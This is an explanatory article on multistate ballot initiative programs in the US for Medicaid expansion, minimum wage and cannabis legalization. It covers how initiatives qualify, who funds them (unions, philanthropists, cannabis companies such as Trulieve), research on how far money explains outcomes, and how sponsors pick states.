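# Donor-funded multistate ballot programs on Medicaid expansion, minimum wage and cannabis

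## What multistate ballot programs are

In about half of the American states, citizens can draft a law, gather signatures for it and put it to a popular vote without the legislature's consent, a proposal known as an initiative. A multistate ballot program, or ballot program for short, is a planned series of similar ballot measures in several states, all backed by the same national organization or donors. Americans have voted on initiatives for more than a century. Since the 1990s, national organizations have used them to pursue the same few policies in multiple states, notably legal cannabis, a higher minimum wage and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

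### How an initiative works

The United States holds no national referendums. Each state writes its own rules for ballot measures, so the steps below describe a common pattern rather than any one state's law. South Dakota was the first state to adopt the process, in 1898, and 22 states had done so by 1918, according to Ballotpedia (2025). In PBS's *U.S. states split on allowing citizen ballot initiatives*, the political scientist Cal Jillson describes its spread in the West as partly a reaction to corruption in the political parties. The process is still heavily used. Voters considered 146 statewide measures of all kinds in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to Treisman's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights* (2026).

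A sponsor writes the measure's text and files it with a state official, usually the attorney general or the secretary of state. It also registers a campaign committee, which must report its contributions. In a ballot program, this is the local committee, which files the measure in its own name even when most of its money comes from elsewhere. Someone then writes the short title and summary that voters will see. In South Dakota, the attorney general does this, and the explanations appear in the South Dakota Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet* (2026). Judges may also review the wording before the vote. Florida's supreme court blocked one cannabis proposal because it found the ballot language misleading.

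The next step is to qualify for the ballot, which mostly means collecting enough valid signatures from registered voters before a deadline. The required number varies widely by state. For the 2025–26 cycle, Ballotpedia's *States with initiative or referendum* lists 15,582 signatures for an ordinary law in North Dakota and 546,651 in California. Some states also require signatures from several regions. Mississippi's constitution requires them from five congressional districts, but the state has had only four since 2001. In 2021 its supreme court held that no petition could comply, so the process is still in the constitution but can't be used.

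Officials check the signatures and can reject many of them. In early 2026, Florida's secretary of state invalidated more than 70,000 signatures on a petition to legalize cannabis, including some from registered voters who had not confirmed their addresses. The measure missed the ballot, as Trela recounts in *Cannabis Policy in 2026*.

In most initiative states, a qualified measure goes straight to the voters. According to Ballotpedia's *Direct Initiative*, nine states have an indirect process for ordinary laws, in which the legislature receives the proposal first and can pass it. In Ohio, for example, a sponsor needs 124,046 signatures to put a proposed law before the legislature, and another 124,046 to put it on the ballot if legislators do not adopt it.

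A ballot measure usually passes with a simple majority of the votes cast on it. Florida, however, requires 60% for constitutional amendments, and a 2024 measure to legalize cannabis failed there with 55.9%. *Initiative Process 101*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes more unusual rules in other states. Nevada voters must approve a constitutional amendment at two consecutive general elections. In Wyoming, an initiative needs yes votes from a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so skipping the question has the same effect as voting no.

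### Statutes, amendments and referred measures

Initiated statutes are ordinary laws passed by voters. Twenty-one states allow them, and in many of these the legislature can amend or repeal them like any other law. Ohio's voters legalized cannabis for adults by initiated statute in 2023, with 57% of the vote. Without needing a second popular vote, legislators later passed a bill that cut the number of plants a person may grow at home from twelve to six and moved the tax revenue to other purposes.

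An initiated amendment changes the state constitution, and the legislature generally cannot undo it without going back to the voters. Eighteen states allow such amendments. In Arkansas, however, the state supreme court recently held that legislators can alter an initiated amendment by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and it upheld their changes to a medical cannabis amendment that voters had approved in 2016. Amendments usually require more signatures than statutes. South Dakota requires 17,508 for a statute and 35,017 for an amendment, though Colorado requires the same number for both. Sponsors often cannot choose between a statute and an amendment. Idaho, Maine and Utah allow initiatives only for statutes, and Florida allows them only for amendments.

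A referred measure is one that the legislature puts on the ballot without a petition. According to Ballotpedia's *Forms of direct democracy in the American states*, every state except Delaware requires a popular vote on constitutional amendments passed by the legislature, so voters decide referred measures even in states where citizens have no right of initiative. Legislators can use these measures against a ballot program. In November 2026, Idahoans voted on an amendment from their legislature that would have barred citizens from legalizing cannabis by initiative, and South Dakotans voted on one that would have ended Medicaid expansion if the federal government cut its share of the cost.

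In American usage, "referendum" often means a petition for a popular vote to block a law the legislature has already passed. Cannabis supporters in Ohio tried this against the 2026 changes but did not collect enough signatures.

### Why sponsors go around legislatures

Ballotpedia counts 26 states with some form of initiative or referendum. Maryland and New Mexico have only the referendum, so citizens can propose a law or an amendment in the other 24. Mississippi's initiative process is unworkable, and Illinois allows initiatives only on the structure and procedures of its legislature. That leaves 22 states where sponsors can use an initiative to propose a policy.

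The appeal of ballot initiatives is clearest where a policy is popular but the legislature refuses to adopt it. This can happen because voters in a legislative election choose among candidates and parties with positions on many issues. A voter may want Medicaid expansion and still back a candidate who opposes it, for reasons unrelated to health insurance. A bill can also stall in committee or be vetoed. An initiative lets voters decide on the one policy directly. Moritz College of Law's *Drugs on the Ballot* traces the cannabis movement's use of initiatives to 1996, when California voters legalized medical cannabis, and describes them as a way to bypass reluctant legislatures.

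Sponsors also use initiatives because they can control the text. Dave Regan, the union leader behind the Fairness Project, the best-known national sponsor of such campaigns, complained in a 2014 memo that bills get watered down on their way out of committee. With an initiative, he wrote, "you end up with what you actually want" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *The Fairness Project*). Sponsors can also use an initiative to pressure legislators. In 2016 California's legislature proposed its own compromise on a $15 minimum wage before a wage initiative had qualified, and the initiative's sponsors withdrew it and counted the outcome as a success.

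One weakness in Regan's argument is that a committee that waters down a bill may also remove the clause that would have caused it to fail. In 2015 Ohio's voters rejected a cannabis initiative by more than 27 points after its provision for ten pre-selected growers raised fears of a monopoly. A legislature could have removed that provision and kept the rest, but voters had to accept or reject the whole text.

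Politicians' support for ballot initiatives tends to depend on whether they hold power. Texas has no statewide initiative, and its Republican Party supported creating one until 1994. The party's interest faded once it controlled the state government. "If you're in government, they become not so appealing," Jerry Patterson, a Republican former land commissioner, told PBS.

### The three policies

All three leave room for state action, but each stands in a different relation to federal law.

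Medicaid is a joint federal and state program. Before the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it covered mainly low-income children, pregnant women, disabled people and the elderly. Other poor adults often did not qualify. The act extended coverage to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. (The statute sets the limit at 133% but disregards a further five percentage points, so both figures appear in ballot measures.) Congress meant the expansion to be compulsory, and a state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid funding as well. In 2012 the Supreme Court held in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* that this threat was unconstitutional coercion, which left each state to decide whether to expand Medicaid.

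If a state expands Medicaid, the federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering the expansion group (the federal match), a much higher share than it pays for most other enrollees. A state that declines forgoes that money. The federal budget law of 2025 worsened the terms by ending an extra payment to newly expanding states and imposing a work requirement (Whitehead 2026, *These Governors-Elect Campaigned on Expanding Medicaid. It Won't Be Easy*).

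The minimum wage is legally the simplest of the three. Congress sets a national floor, and states may go above it without federal permission or money. The floor has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and CBS News' *16 states and dozens of communities will raise their minimum wage* confirms that it had not changed as of December 2026. Because the floor does not rise with prices, it buys less each year.

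States that legalize cannabis act against federal law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put the drug in Schedule I, the most restrictive category. A state can repeal its own penalties and license its own shops, and federal authorities cannot force state police to enforce the federal ban. But the ban remains, and so does the risk that federal law will override, or preempt, state law. Federal authorities have mostly tolerated state markets. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products under state medical licenses to the less restrictive Schedule III. It sent the question of moving the drug as a whole to an administrative hearing, where the Drug Enforcement Administration had just filed its final brief in early November (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Adult-use cannabis, which adults buy without a medical reason, therefore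 remained illegal under federal law.

### What makes a series of campaigns a program

A ballot program repeats the same kind of measure, works from a shared template, keeps staff between elections, and has donors who fund it from state to state. A single campaign can be large and well funded without belonging to a program. For example, local people may write a measure, raise money for it, and close the office after the vote, whatever the result.

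The Fairness Project is one example of a multistate ballot program. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign for laws. It started in Washington, D.C., in October 2015 with backing from organized labor. It first worked to raise state minimum wages and turned to Medicaid in 2017. According to Ballotpedia, it supported Medicaid expansion initiatives in eight states between 2017 and 2022, and voters approved seven of them.

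A template sets the core of the policy and leaves a good deal to local judgment. Of the four statewide wage initiatives the group backed in 2016, those in Arizona, Colorado and Maine aimed for $12 an hour by 2020, while Washington State's went to $13.50. The Medicaid measures all used the income limit from the federal law but differed in how they would fund the state's share. Utah's proposed a small increase in the sales tax, and Montana's proposed an increase in tobacco taxes.

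The Fairness Project employs regional campaign directors, one of whom has worked on 11 measures, including a Medicaid expansion in South Dakota, a wage increase in Nebraska and abortion rights in Michigan. Its staff help local committees with budgets, vendors and messages, build statistical models of which voters might support a measure, and steer donors from around the country to the committees. The organization may be a campaign's main funder or a fairly minor one. In 2018, it supplied $1.69 million of the $2.97 million raised by Nebraska's Medicaid campaign, but just over $62,000 for Idaho's.

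Unlike a committee that dissolves after election day, a permanent organization can also defend the ballot measure process. The Fairness Project, for example, has opposed proposals in Arkansas, Ohio and South Dakota to raise the share of the vote needed to pass ballot measures.

Cannabis has had several national sponsors. Activists founded the Marijuana Policy Project in 1995, and it has drafted and helped run legalization initiatives in many states. The Drug Policy Alliance, formed by a merger in 2000, aims more broadly to end criminal punishment for drug use, and cannabis measures are one part of its work. New Approach PAC, a political action committee active since 2014, has financed cannabis initiatives and, later, measures on psychedelic drugs. These groups have often backed the same campaign, so the cannabis program has never had a single lead organization, as the Medicaid program has.

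### The tally in late 2026

Forty states have adopted Medicaid expansion, seven of them through initiatives that the Fairness Project supported. KFF's *What the Recent Elections and an Evolving Federal Policy Landscape Could Mean* (2026) counts ten that have not, and names Georgia, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin as the ones to watch because all four have just elected governors who favor expansion. None of those four has a statewide initiative process, so the decision lies with legislators. Of the other six, only Florida and Wyoming have a working one. Wetsch's *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* (2026) reports that South Dakota voters in November rejected the amendment that would have tied expansion to the 90% federal match.

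Seventeen states and Washington, D.C., have a minimum wage of at least $15 an hour, and Michigan will join them on January 1, 2027. Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages that day through legislation, ballot measures or automatic inflation adjustments. More workers will then live in states with a minimum of $15 or more than in states with a minimum of $7.25, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages on January 1*.

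Adult-use cannabis is legal in 24 states, 14 of which legalized it by popular vote. Medical cannabis is legal in 39 by the Moritz College of Law's count, 19 of them by ballot. No state has legalized adult use since 2024, and the November 2026 votes were on measures to restrict legalization. Massachusetts kept its legal market, with the repeal measure trailing by roughly three to one in the count reported in NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). Idaho's amendment against cannabis initiatives also failed (Angell, 2026, *Massachusetts voters reject cannabis legalization rollback measure*), so Idahoans can still legalize cannabis by initiative, though they have yet to do so.

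## Raising the money: unions, hospitals, philanthropists and cannabis companies

A sponsor has to spend heavily long before the vote. It pays first for polling and legal drafting, then for the petition, and then for advertising. Most large campaigns hire signature gatherers for the petition. Whyte (2015) analyzed state records for the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, and found that the firms selling these services took in at least $400 million from 85 statewide measures in 2014. A California consultant told her that passing a controversial measure there costs at least $25 million.

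The earliest donations are the riskiest, because a donor who pays for a petition gets nothing back if the measure fails to qualify. Unions, philanthropists and companies have each taken that risk, for different reasons.

### The union and the hospitals

The Fairness Project grew out of SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West (SEIU-UHW), the California health care union that Dave Regan leads. KPBS's *This group gets left-leaning policies passed in red states*, an NPR report from 2023, calls the organization the union's "brainchild." Regan told NPR that the idea was to use ballot measures on quality-of-life issues. "We need to speak to the common good," he said. His members in California gain little directly from most of these campaigns, such as the one to raise Missouri's minimum wage. Medicaid expansion, however, brings money into hospitals, which employ the kind of worker the union organizes.

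As a 501(c)(4), the Fairness Project does not have to disclose its funders. When it gives to a local committee, the state filing lists the Fairness Project but not its funders, so the filings do not show how much of the group's money still comes from its founding union. A spokesperson declined to give NPR a list of funders but said that unions, foundations and individuals all contribute.

Much of the organization's early help is expertise. It surveys voters to see whether a proposal could win, checks that the text can withstand a lawsuit and helps set up the signature drive. In 2017, Missouri advocates asked it for this kind of help with a statewide minimum wage initiative after state lawmakers overruled local increases in Kansas City and St. Louis.

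NPR found from campaign finance records that the Fairness Project is rarely a campaign's biggest donor. It supplied more than half the money for Nebraska's 2018 Medicaid campaign, but its small gift in Idaho that year was more typical. Other backers include progressive nonprofits, some of which do not disclose their own donors. Medicaid campaigns also receive money from business and health care associations.

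Hospitals have a financial interest in Medicaid expansion because they must treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay, and expansion replaces some of those unpaid bills with Medicaid payments. Their support may be worth more than the money they give, because a hospital association that backs a measure is not paying to defeat it. WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* describes a study by McMurtry, Siamof and Youssef in which each additional $1 million of opposition spending was associated with roughly 8–10% lower odds of passage.

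Minimum wage campaigns have no such industry on their side, since employers bear the cost, but they can still be cheap. According to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to Florida ballot measure campaigns*, supporters of Florida's $15 minimum wage raised $6.3 million in 2020 and opponents raised $0.7 million, and the measure passed even though the state requires 60% of the vote.

### From three billionaires to a pooled fund

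The financier George Soros, Peter Lewis of the insurer Progressive, and University of Phoenix founder John Sperling paid for much of the early cannabis program. The most detailed account of their giving is *Tracking the Money That's Legalizing Marijuana And Why It Matters* (2017), by National Families in Action, which opposes legalization. It describes Soros telling advocacy groups in the early 1990s that he would fund them if they stopped campaigning for outright legalization and chose winnable issues such as medical cannabis.

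The first test was in California, where local activists had written a medical cannabis initiative for 1996 but their effort to get it on the ballot fell apart. Ethan Nadelmann, who led a drug policy group that Soros funded, hired a professional campaign firm to rescue it. Bill Zimmerman, a partner in that firm, later told a conference of cannabis activists how they had won: "We came in with outside money. We bought the signatures."

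The table gives National Families in Action's totals for several campaigns. The totals from 2004 onward are based on data from the National Institute on Money in State Politics, and the earlier ones are less complete.

| Campaign | From the three billionaires and their groups | All supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, medical, 1996 | $1.58 million | $2.48 million | $0.03 million | Passed |
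| Arizona, medical, 1996 | $1.63 million | $1.63 million | None listed | Passed |
| Alaska, adult-use, 2004 | $0.88 million | $0.99 million | $0.03 million | Failed |
| Arizona, medical, 2010 | $0.59 million | $0.79 million | $0.03 million | Passed |
| Alaska, adult-use, 2014 | $0.94 million | $1.12 million | $0.19 million | Passed |
| Arizona, adult-use, 2016 | $2.36 million | $6.58 million | $8.67 million | Failed |

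The second column overstates what the billionaires gave, because it counts every dollar from the organizations that Soros and Lewis supported, including money from other donors. Nadelmann told The Washington Times (2014) that Soros provided about $4 million a year to the Drug Policy Alliance, roughly a third of its general operating budget. The rest came from foundations, other wealthy people and about 25,000 small donors.

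Even so, Soros spent at least $80 million between 1994 and 2014 on loosening drug laws, by Philanthropy Roundtable's estimate, and Lewis nearly matched him. They wanted to change policy, and they kept giving after defeats. The model was weak because it depended on so few donors, two of whom died within two years, Lewis in 2013 and Sperling in 2014.

Graham Boyd, a lawyer who had worked closely with Lewis, set up New Approach PAC in April 2014, partly to address that problem. Most of its funding came from Lewis's fortune. It is a 527 organization, a political group that must report its donors to the Internal Revenue Service. Donors gave to a single fund, and the PAC decided which states to spend the money in.

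Pooling also let New Approach PAC save money between elections. ProPublica's *New Approach PAC*, which compiles the group's electronic filings, shows that it raised $6.8 million in 2015 and spent only about $235,000. The next year it spent $13 million, almost twice what it raised. The 2016 legalization campaign in Massachusetts alone received $4.35 million, according to Ballotpedia's *New Approach PAC*. The group could also fund campaigns well before a vote. By the end of 2019, almost a year before South Dakotans voted on two cannabis measures, it had provided 93% of the $989,503 raised by the committees supporting them.

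New Approach PAC has reported $35.3 million in contributions since 2014. Contributions peaked at $10.7 million in 2020, then dropped to $2.8 million in 2022 and $60,000 in 2024. Its filings for January to November 2025 list none. Some of the donors had moved on to funding campaigns on psychedelic drugs. Ballotpedia credits the group with $4.6 million for Colorado's psychedelics initiative in 2022. That is more than the PAC's total reported spending that year, so part of it probably came from its sister organization, the New Approach Advocacy Fund.

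### Companies pay to enlarge their market

When Colorado legalized cannabis in 2012, only two of the campaign's 17 major donors had ties to the cannabis industry, and they gave $42,000 of the $3.3 million raised. Legalization then created companies that stood to profit if it spread. In the summer of 2016, the Center for Public Integrity examined all donors who had given at least $5,000 to that year's adult-use campaigns. In Nevada, at least 39 of 47 such donors had a financial interest in a larger legal market, and those donors had given $625,000 of the campaign's first $1 million or so. They included more than a dozen medical dispensaries and five beer distributors. The measure would give the dispensaries the first chance to sell cannabis to all adults, and the distributors the first chance to transport it.

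Across the five states with adult-use cannabis measures, activists had still provided about $7 million of $11.6 million. Counting donors overstates the cannabis industry's role at the time. In Massachusetts, 11 of the 18 major donors came from the industry, but they had given only $80,000 of nearly $500,000.

That changed within six years. Five states voted on adult-use cannabis in 2022. MJBizDaily's *Marijuana firms main funders of recent legalization efforts, overtaking advocacy groups* (2023) reported that cannabis companies gave at least $19.05 million of the nearly $20 million that supporters raised. In Arkansas, companies gave all but about $20,000 of the $13.97 million raised, and Missouri's committee listed one check from an individual, for $500.

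The advocacy groups had asked for this help. In 2016 the Marijuana Policy Project's spokesman, Mason Tvert, complained that most cannabis businesses were contributing nothing. Others in the movement distrusted the new donors. Dan Riffle resigned as a lobbyist for the Marijuana Policy Project over its closeness to the industry, arguing that companies would always try to increase demand for the drug. Nadelmann feared more measures like Ohio's failed 2015 initiative, in which the investors who paid for the campaign were also the pre-selected growers. The Ohio campaign raised $20 million, according to Cannabis Business Times.

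Cannabis companies have a reason to prefer laws that allow few licenses and ban home growing, because both limits protect their sales. In 2022, Arkansas voters rejected a measure that banned home growing and gave existing medical growers the first chance at the new market. Shaleen Title, a former cannabis regulator in Massachusetts, attributes such defeats to voters recognizing an attempt to create a monopoly. The 2022 results only partly support her explanation. Missouri's measure passed, although its campaign was also funded almost entirely by companies, and North Dakota's failed with most of its money coming from advocacy groups.

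Some opponents also had commercial motives. Fortune's *Deep-Pocketed Donors Fighting the Pot-Legalization Movement* (2016) reported that Insys Therapeutics, which was developing a synthetic version of cannabis's psychoactive ingredient, gave at least $500,000 against Arizona's 2016 measure. The company said it objected because cannabis had not gone through the federal process for proving a drug safe. Sheldon Adelson, a casino owner, spent $2 million in Nevada and $1 million in Massachusetts. In California, police and prison guard groups gave nearly half a million dollars, according to Huddleston (2016). Of the five states that voted on adult-use measures that year, only Arizona rejected its measure, and opponents there ended up raising more than supporters.

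By the 2020 elections, Adelson had stopped giving to the opposition, and a court had sentenced Insys's founder to prison for bribery and fraud (Leafly, 2020). Opponents in most of the states voting that year were short of money.

### Florida's Amendment 3

Florida's 2024 campaign was the most expensive cannabis legalization campaign in history, and one company paid for nearly all of it. Amendment 3 would have allowed adults aged 21 and over to buy cannabis from the state's existing medical operators. It would not have legalized home growing, and it would have let the legislature decide whether to license new companies.

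Trulieve, the largest of those operators, already sold more than a third of Florida's medical cannabis. By election day it had given $144.6 million of the $152.27 million in cash raised by the local committee, Smart & Safe Florida, according to Jacksonville Today's *Voters say no to recreational marijuana* (2024). Several competitors gave far smaller amounts. Insurance Journal's *In Florida's Weed Wars, Griffin and DeSantis Clash With Trump* (2024) reported that Trulieve had annual sales of just over $1 billion and expected legalization to bring 2.7 million Floridians into the legal market. Its chief executive, Kim Rivers, said collecting and certifying the signatures had cost $40 million and that the 60% threshold made the campaign expensive to win.

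MJBizDaily's *Longtime marijuana advocacy groups absent from 2024 ballot in FL, ND* (2024) found no contributions from two older advocacy groups, New Approach and the Marijuana Policy Project, and a third, the Drug Policy Alliance, also stayed out. The Marijuana Policy Project ran a deficit in 2022, and its board chair, Brian Vicente, said that no philanthropist or nonprofit could cover a campaign of Florida's size. The group offered Smart & Safe Florida advice but had received no reply as of September. The campaign therefore had no national ally that had experience winning such votes but no stake in Florida's cannabis sales.

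The opposition started late. At the end of June, three opposing committees had raised a combined $125,200, according to MJBizDaily's *Florida recreational cannabis legalization opponents get $12 million donation*, while supporters had more than $66 million. On July 30, Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, gave $12 million to Keep Florida Clean, a committee chaired by Governor Ron DeSantis's chief of staff, James Uthmeier. Griffin, who had moved his family and firm to Miami two years earlier, argued that legal cannabis would increase crime and harm children. Other wealthy Floridians gave little. DeSantis's Florida Freedom Fund, a second committee that also opposed an abortion rights amendment, received $1 million from the philanthropist Trish Duggan and $500,000 from a Philip Morris International company, according to MJBizDaily's *Trulieve Cannabis spending in Florida's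 adult-use campaign tops $140 million*.

DeSantis also had public resources. State agencies ran advertisements about the dangers of cannabis, and one department set aside $4 million for them. Reports of a larger sum emerged after the vote. In 2024 Florida reached a $67 million settlement with Centene, a contractor for its Medicaid program, and $10 million of it went to the Hope Florida Foundation, a charity linked to the governor's wife. The foundation split the money equally between two nonprofits, which within days gave $8.5 million to Keep Florida Clean, according to Jacksonville Today's *Leaked Hope Florida grand jury report* (2026). That equals more than a third of what the committee had raised by late October.

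A grand jury concluded that officials had misappropriated the $10 million and used it for political purposes. It recommended no charges because no witness would say who had decided to send the money to the charity. DeSantis insists nobody broke the law, and Uthmeier called the renewed interest in the findings a politically motivated hoax (Vertuno, 2026, *DeSantis administration diverted $10 million meant to help poor children*). It is unclear how much of the money paid for the fight against cannabis, since Keep Florida Clean also opposed the abortion amendment and passed $9 million to the state Republican Party.

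DeSantis made Trulieve's spending his main argument against the amendment. He said no company would give so much unless the amendment guaranteed it "a massive profit stream." An opposition advertisement examined by PolitiFact called the proposal "the monopoly amendment." It would not have created a monopoly, because Trulieve's competitors would have gained the same right to sell, but it did favor companies already in the market, the largest of which was Trulieve.

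In the final count, supporters had raised $153.8 million and opponents $33.6 million. The measure won 55.9% of the vote, which would have been enough in most states. Oregon legalized cannabis with 56% and Missouri with 53%. Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 3 exceeds previous records for marijuana legalization campaign contributions* (2024) reports that only one adult-use initiative had received more than 60% before 2024, Arizona's in 2020, with 60.03%. The polls do not show whether the opposition changed the outcome. One put support at 56% before the late advertising, and another put it at 60% in the last week of October.

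### How far money explains the results

The main peer-reviewed study of the question, *The Grassroots of Grass* (2020), covers 32 cannabis initiatives from 2004 to 2016. It combined campaign contributions with political and demographic data for each state. After exploring 15 possible explanatory factors, it estimated the effects of four: the year of the vote, turnout, the share of the population born before 1946, and supporters' funding advantage over opponents.

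The funding advantage was not significantly associated with the share of voters who voted yes. It was significantly associated with whether a measure passed, but that association disappeared once the analysis adjusted for a single anomalous result, leaving only the year as significant. Each later year was associated with 2.02 times the odds of passage, so a measure with an even chance in one year would have had about a two-in-three chance the next.

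Neither association is necessarily causal. The year is most likely a proxy for the steady growth in public support for legalization. The trend also extrapolates poorly. If the odds of passage had doubled every year from an even chance in 2016, passage would have been almost certain by 2022, but three of the five states that voted that year rejected legalization. By then most of the states friendliest to cannabis had already legalized it.

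The effect of money is harder to interpret because donors do not choose campaigns at random. Sponsors poll before they file, and donors prefer measures that look likely to win, so a well-funded measure may pass because it was popular from the start. Spending can also look less effective than it is. If both sides spend most when a race is close, an effective campaign may be expensive and still get a mediocre result. With only 32 cases, a study can't easily separate these possibilities. The same caution applies to the WashU finding on opposition spending, since opponents may save their money for measures they expect to defeat.

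Ballotpedia's figures for 24 adult-use measures between 2010 and 2023 also suggest that a funding lead is not enough to win. Supporters raised more than opponents in all 16 victories and in six of the eight defeats. Their average lead was $5.03 million when they won and $4.84 million when they lost.

Alaska offers a closer comparison because the same state voted twice. In 2004, supporters of legalizing cannabis outraised opponents by about 36 to 1 and lost. In 2014, they outraised opponents by only 6 to 1 and won with 53%. National Families in Action argues that cannabis would probably still be illegal in Alaska if the billionaires had stayed out of the 2014 campaign. Outside money may well have been necessary to put the question on the ballot, but opinion in Alaska had to change before legalization could win.

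### Undisclosed and out-of-state money

Critics of these programs object that people who will never live under a law pay to pass it. Donors outside Alaska provided about 98% of the money for its 2014 measure, and National Families in Action objects that such sponsors leave local taxpayers with the costs. In Arizona, a spokesman for the campaign against a renewable energy measure made a similar complaint, telling the Center for Public Integrity that a California billionaire was trying to "cram this thing down our throats."

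Defenders of the practice usually argue that donors can put a measure on the ballot, but voters decide whether it passes. Daniel Smith, a political scientist at the University of Florida, told the same newsroom that it is legal and in some ways less corrupt than giving money to lawmakers. Supporters of the Fairness Project can add that its measures have passed in states that elect Republicans, where they needed votes from many people who don't share its politics.

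This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about out-of-state money, but a weaker one to the complaint about secrecy. Voters can't find out who is behind a campaign from a filing that names only a nonprofit. A right-leaning research group that investigates union spending has criticized the Fairness Project for this. The Fairness Project replied that unions, foundations and individuals support it, without naming any. A national sponsor can disclose its contributors and still raise tens of millions of dollars, as New Approach PAC, a 527 organization, has done.

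Opponents of legalization also use 501(c)(4) groups. The 501(c)(4) arm of Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the most prominent national group against legalization, gave about $3.2 million to the campaign to repeal Massachusetts' adult-use law, according to *SAM Contributes $3.2 Million in Dark Money to Massachusetts Cannabis Prohibition Campaign* (Lange, 2026).

Disclosure exposes sponsors to attack, as it did in Florida. Trulieve, a Florida company, gave openly, so its opponents could quote the exact amount of its contributions in their speeches. Floridians learned about the Medicaid settlement money, however, only after they had voted.

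## Choosing the states

A national sponsor tries to rule out unpromising states before it pays for a petition. It can answer some questions from a state's constitution and insurance statistics, but others require polling, cost estimates and a judgment about local allies. The Fairness Project's choices on Medicaid are unusually well documented, partly because its staff have had to explain why they were not campaigning in the remaining states that had not expanded the program.

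### What a sponsor checks

The state must let citizens propose the policy. By late 2022, that left only Florida and Wyoming as candidates for a Medicaid initiative, according to Axios' *Nonprofit scores with progressive health ballot measures in red states*. Limits on subject matter can also make a state suitable for one ballot program but not another. In Wyoming, an initiative cannot force lawmakers to appropriate money, which is a serious obstacle for Medicaid because it needs state funds, but not for a minimum wage that private employers pay.

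Sponsors next consider how many people the policy would reach, which depends on whom they count. In July 2026 KFF estimated that 1.2 million adults in the ten states that had not expanded Medicaid were in the "coverage gap", earning too much for their state's Medicaid program but too little for federal help with private insurance. Another 1.2 million uninsured people had slightly higher incomes and would also become eligible, as Becker's reported in *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*. Campaigns sometimes use larger numbers. The Florida campaign's figure of 1.4 million people in the gap, from WPTV's *Florida's Medicaid expansion effort delayed until 2028 as petition costs soar*, is higher than KFF's total for all ten states.

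The Medicaid program won in Maine, Idaho, Nebraska, Utah, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Missouri. The largest of these, Missouri, has only about six million people, so the program did not choose states by how many people it could reach. But this is weak evidence that the Fairness Project preferred small states, because Florida was the only large state without expansion where an initiative was possible.

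Early polling helps a sponsor judge whether a measure can win, but its chances also depend on the share of the vote the state requires. Suppose a poll finds 58% support, and the final vote is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of four points. The measure has a 98% chance of clearing a 50% threshold but only a 31% chance of clearing 60%. In June 2022, South Dakota voters rejected a proposal to require 60% for measures with large costs. Five months later, Medicaid expansion won there with 56%. Of the program's seven winning measures, only Idaho's received more than 60%.

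Sponsors must collect more signatures than a state officially requires because officials reject some as invalid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Final Order on Merits* (2026) cites testimony from Mark Earley, a Florida county elections supervisor, that officials find at least a third of initiative petitions invalid. At that rate, a sponsor that needs 880,000 valid signatures must collect about 1.3 million. Smart & Safe Florida (2026), the cannabis committee, told the same court that its 2026 drive needed about 1.5 million. By early May 2025 it had 12 offices and roughly 1,300 paid circulators, who were collecting about 78,000 signatures a week.

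Geographic requirements add to the cost of a signature drive. Florida's constitution requires signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last presidential election, both statewide and in at least half of the 28 congressional districts. Circulators at a large event in Orlando meet voters from all over the state, but the sponsor must deliver each form to the elections supervisor in the signer's own county. Court rulings can change these costs during a drive. In July 2026 a federal judge threw out some of Arkansas's restrictions on gathering signatures, as WDBO reported in *Challengers score victories in lawsuit against Arkansas' restrictions on citizen ballot initiatives* (2026).

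A national sponsor also needs local partners who can make the case to their neighbors. In South Dakota, these partners included the state's biggest hospitals, interfaith leaders, farmers' unions and businesses. In Idaho, Kelly Hall, the Fairness Project's executive director, told Axios that some of the people collecting signatures in 2018 wore MAGA hats and called themselves "Trump voters for Medicaid." A Washington organization can pay for advertising, but it would struggle to recruit volunteers like these on its own.

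Finally, a sponsor looks at how the legislature has treated earlier initiatives. If lawmakers have weakened statutes that voters passed, a constitutional amendment may be worth the extra signatures. The Fairness Project backed amendments in Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota. Hall explained the choice in a press quotation the group has collected, saying that legislators could not change the amendments "without going back to voters." Lawmakers can also tighten the petition rules before a measure reaches the ballot. By Hall's count, Republican legislators were trying to make qualification harder in 16 of 23 states with ballot measures.

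### The ten states without Medicaid expansion

The legal test alone eliminates most of the states on KFF's *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026).

| State | Route by initiative | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, South Carolina, Tennessee | None | The decision lies with the legislature |
| Georgia | None | Covers adults up to the poverty level who meet a work requirement; governor-elect favors expansion |
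| Kansas | None | Governor-elect favors expansion |
| Texas | None | Parents qualify only up to 15% of the poverty level; governor-elect favors expansion |
| Wisconsin | None | Covers adults up to the poverty level; governor-elect favors expansion |
| Mississippi | Unusable since 2021 | No petition can meet the signature rule |
| Wyoming | Statutes only, and none that forces spending | Not expanded; advocates have favored the legislature |
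| Florida | Amendments only, with a 60% threshold | Petition under way for 2028 |

Mississippi looked like a possible next state until May 2021, when its supreme court struck down a medical cannabis amendment that voters had approved the previous November. This was the ruling on congressional districts that left the initiative process unusable. Supporters of Medicaid expansion had just begun their own petition and suspended it within days. Donor funding cannot fix this, because the process can only be restored by a constitutional amendment, which only the legislature can now put on the ballot.

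Wyoming has a working initiative process, but voters there last enacted a citizens' initiative in 1992, according to KFF Health News' *Why Medicaid Expansion Ballots May Hit a Dead End*. The state constitution requires signatures equal to 15% of the people who voted in the last general election, and the sponsor must reach that share in at least two-thirds of the counties. Based on 2024 turnout, a sponsor would need about 40,000 signatures in a state with fewer than 600,000 residents. If the measure reaches the ballot, skipped questions count as no votes.

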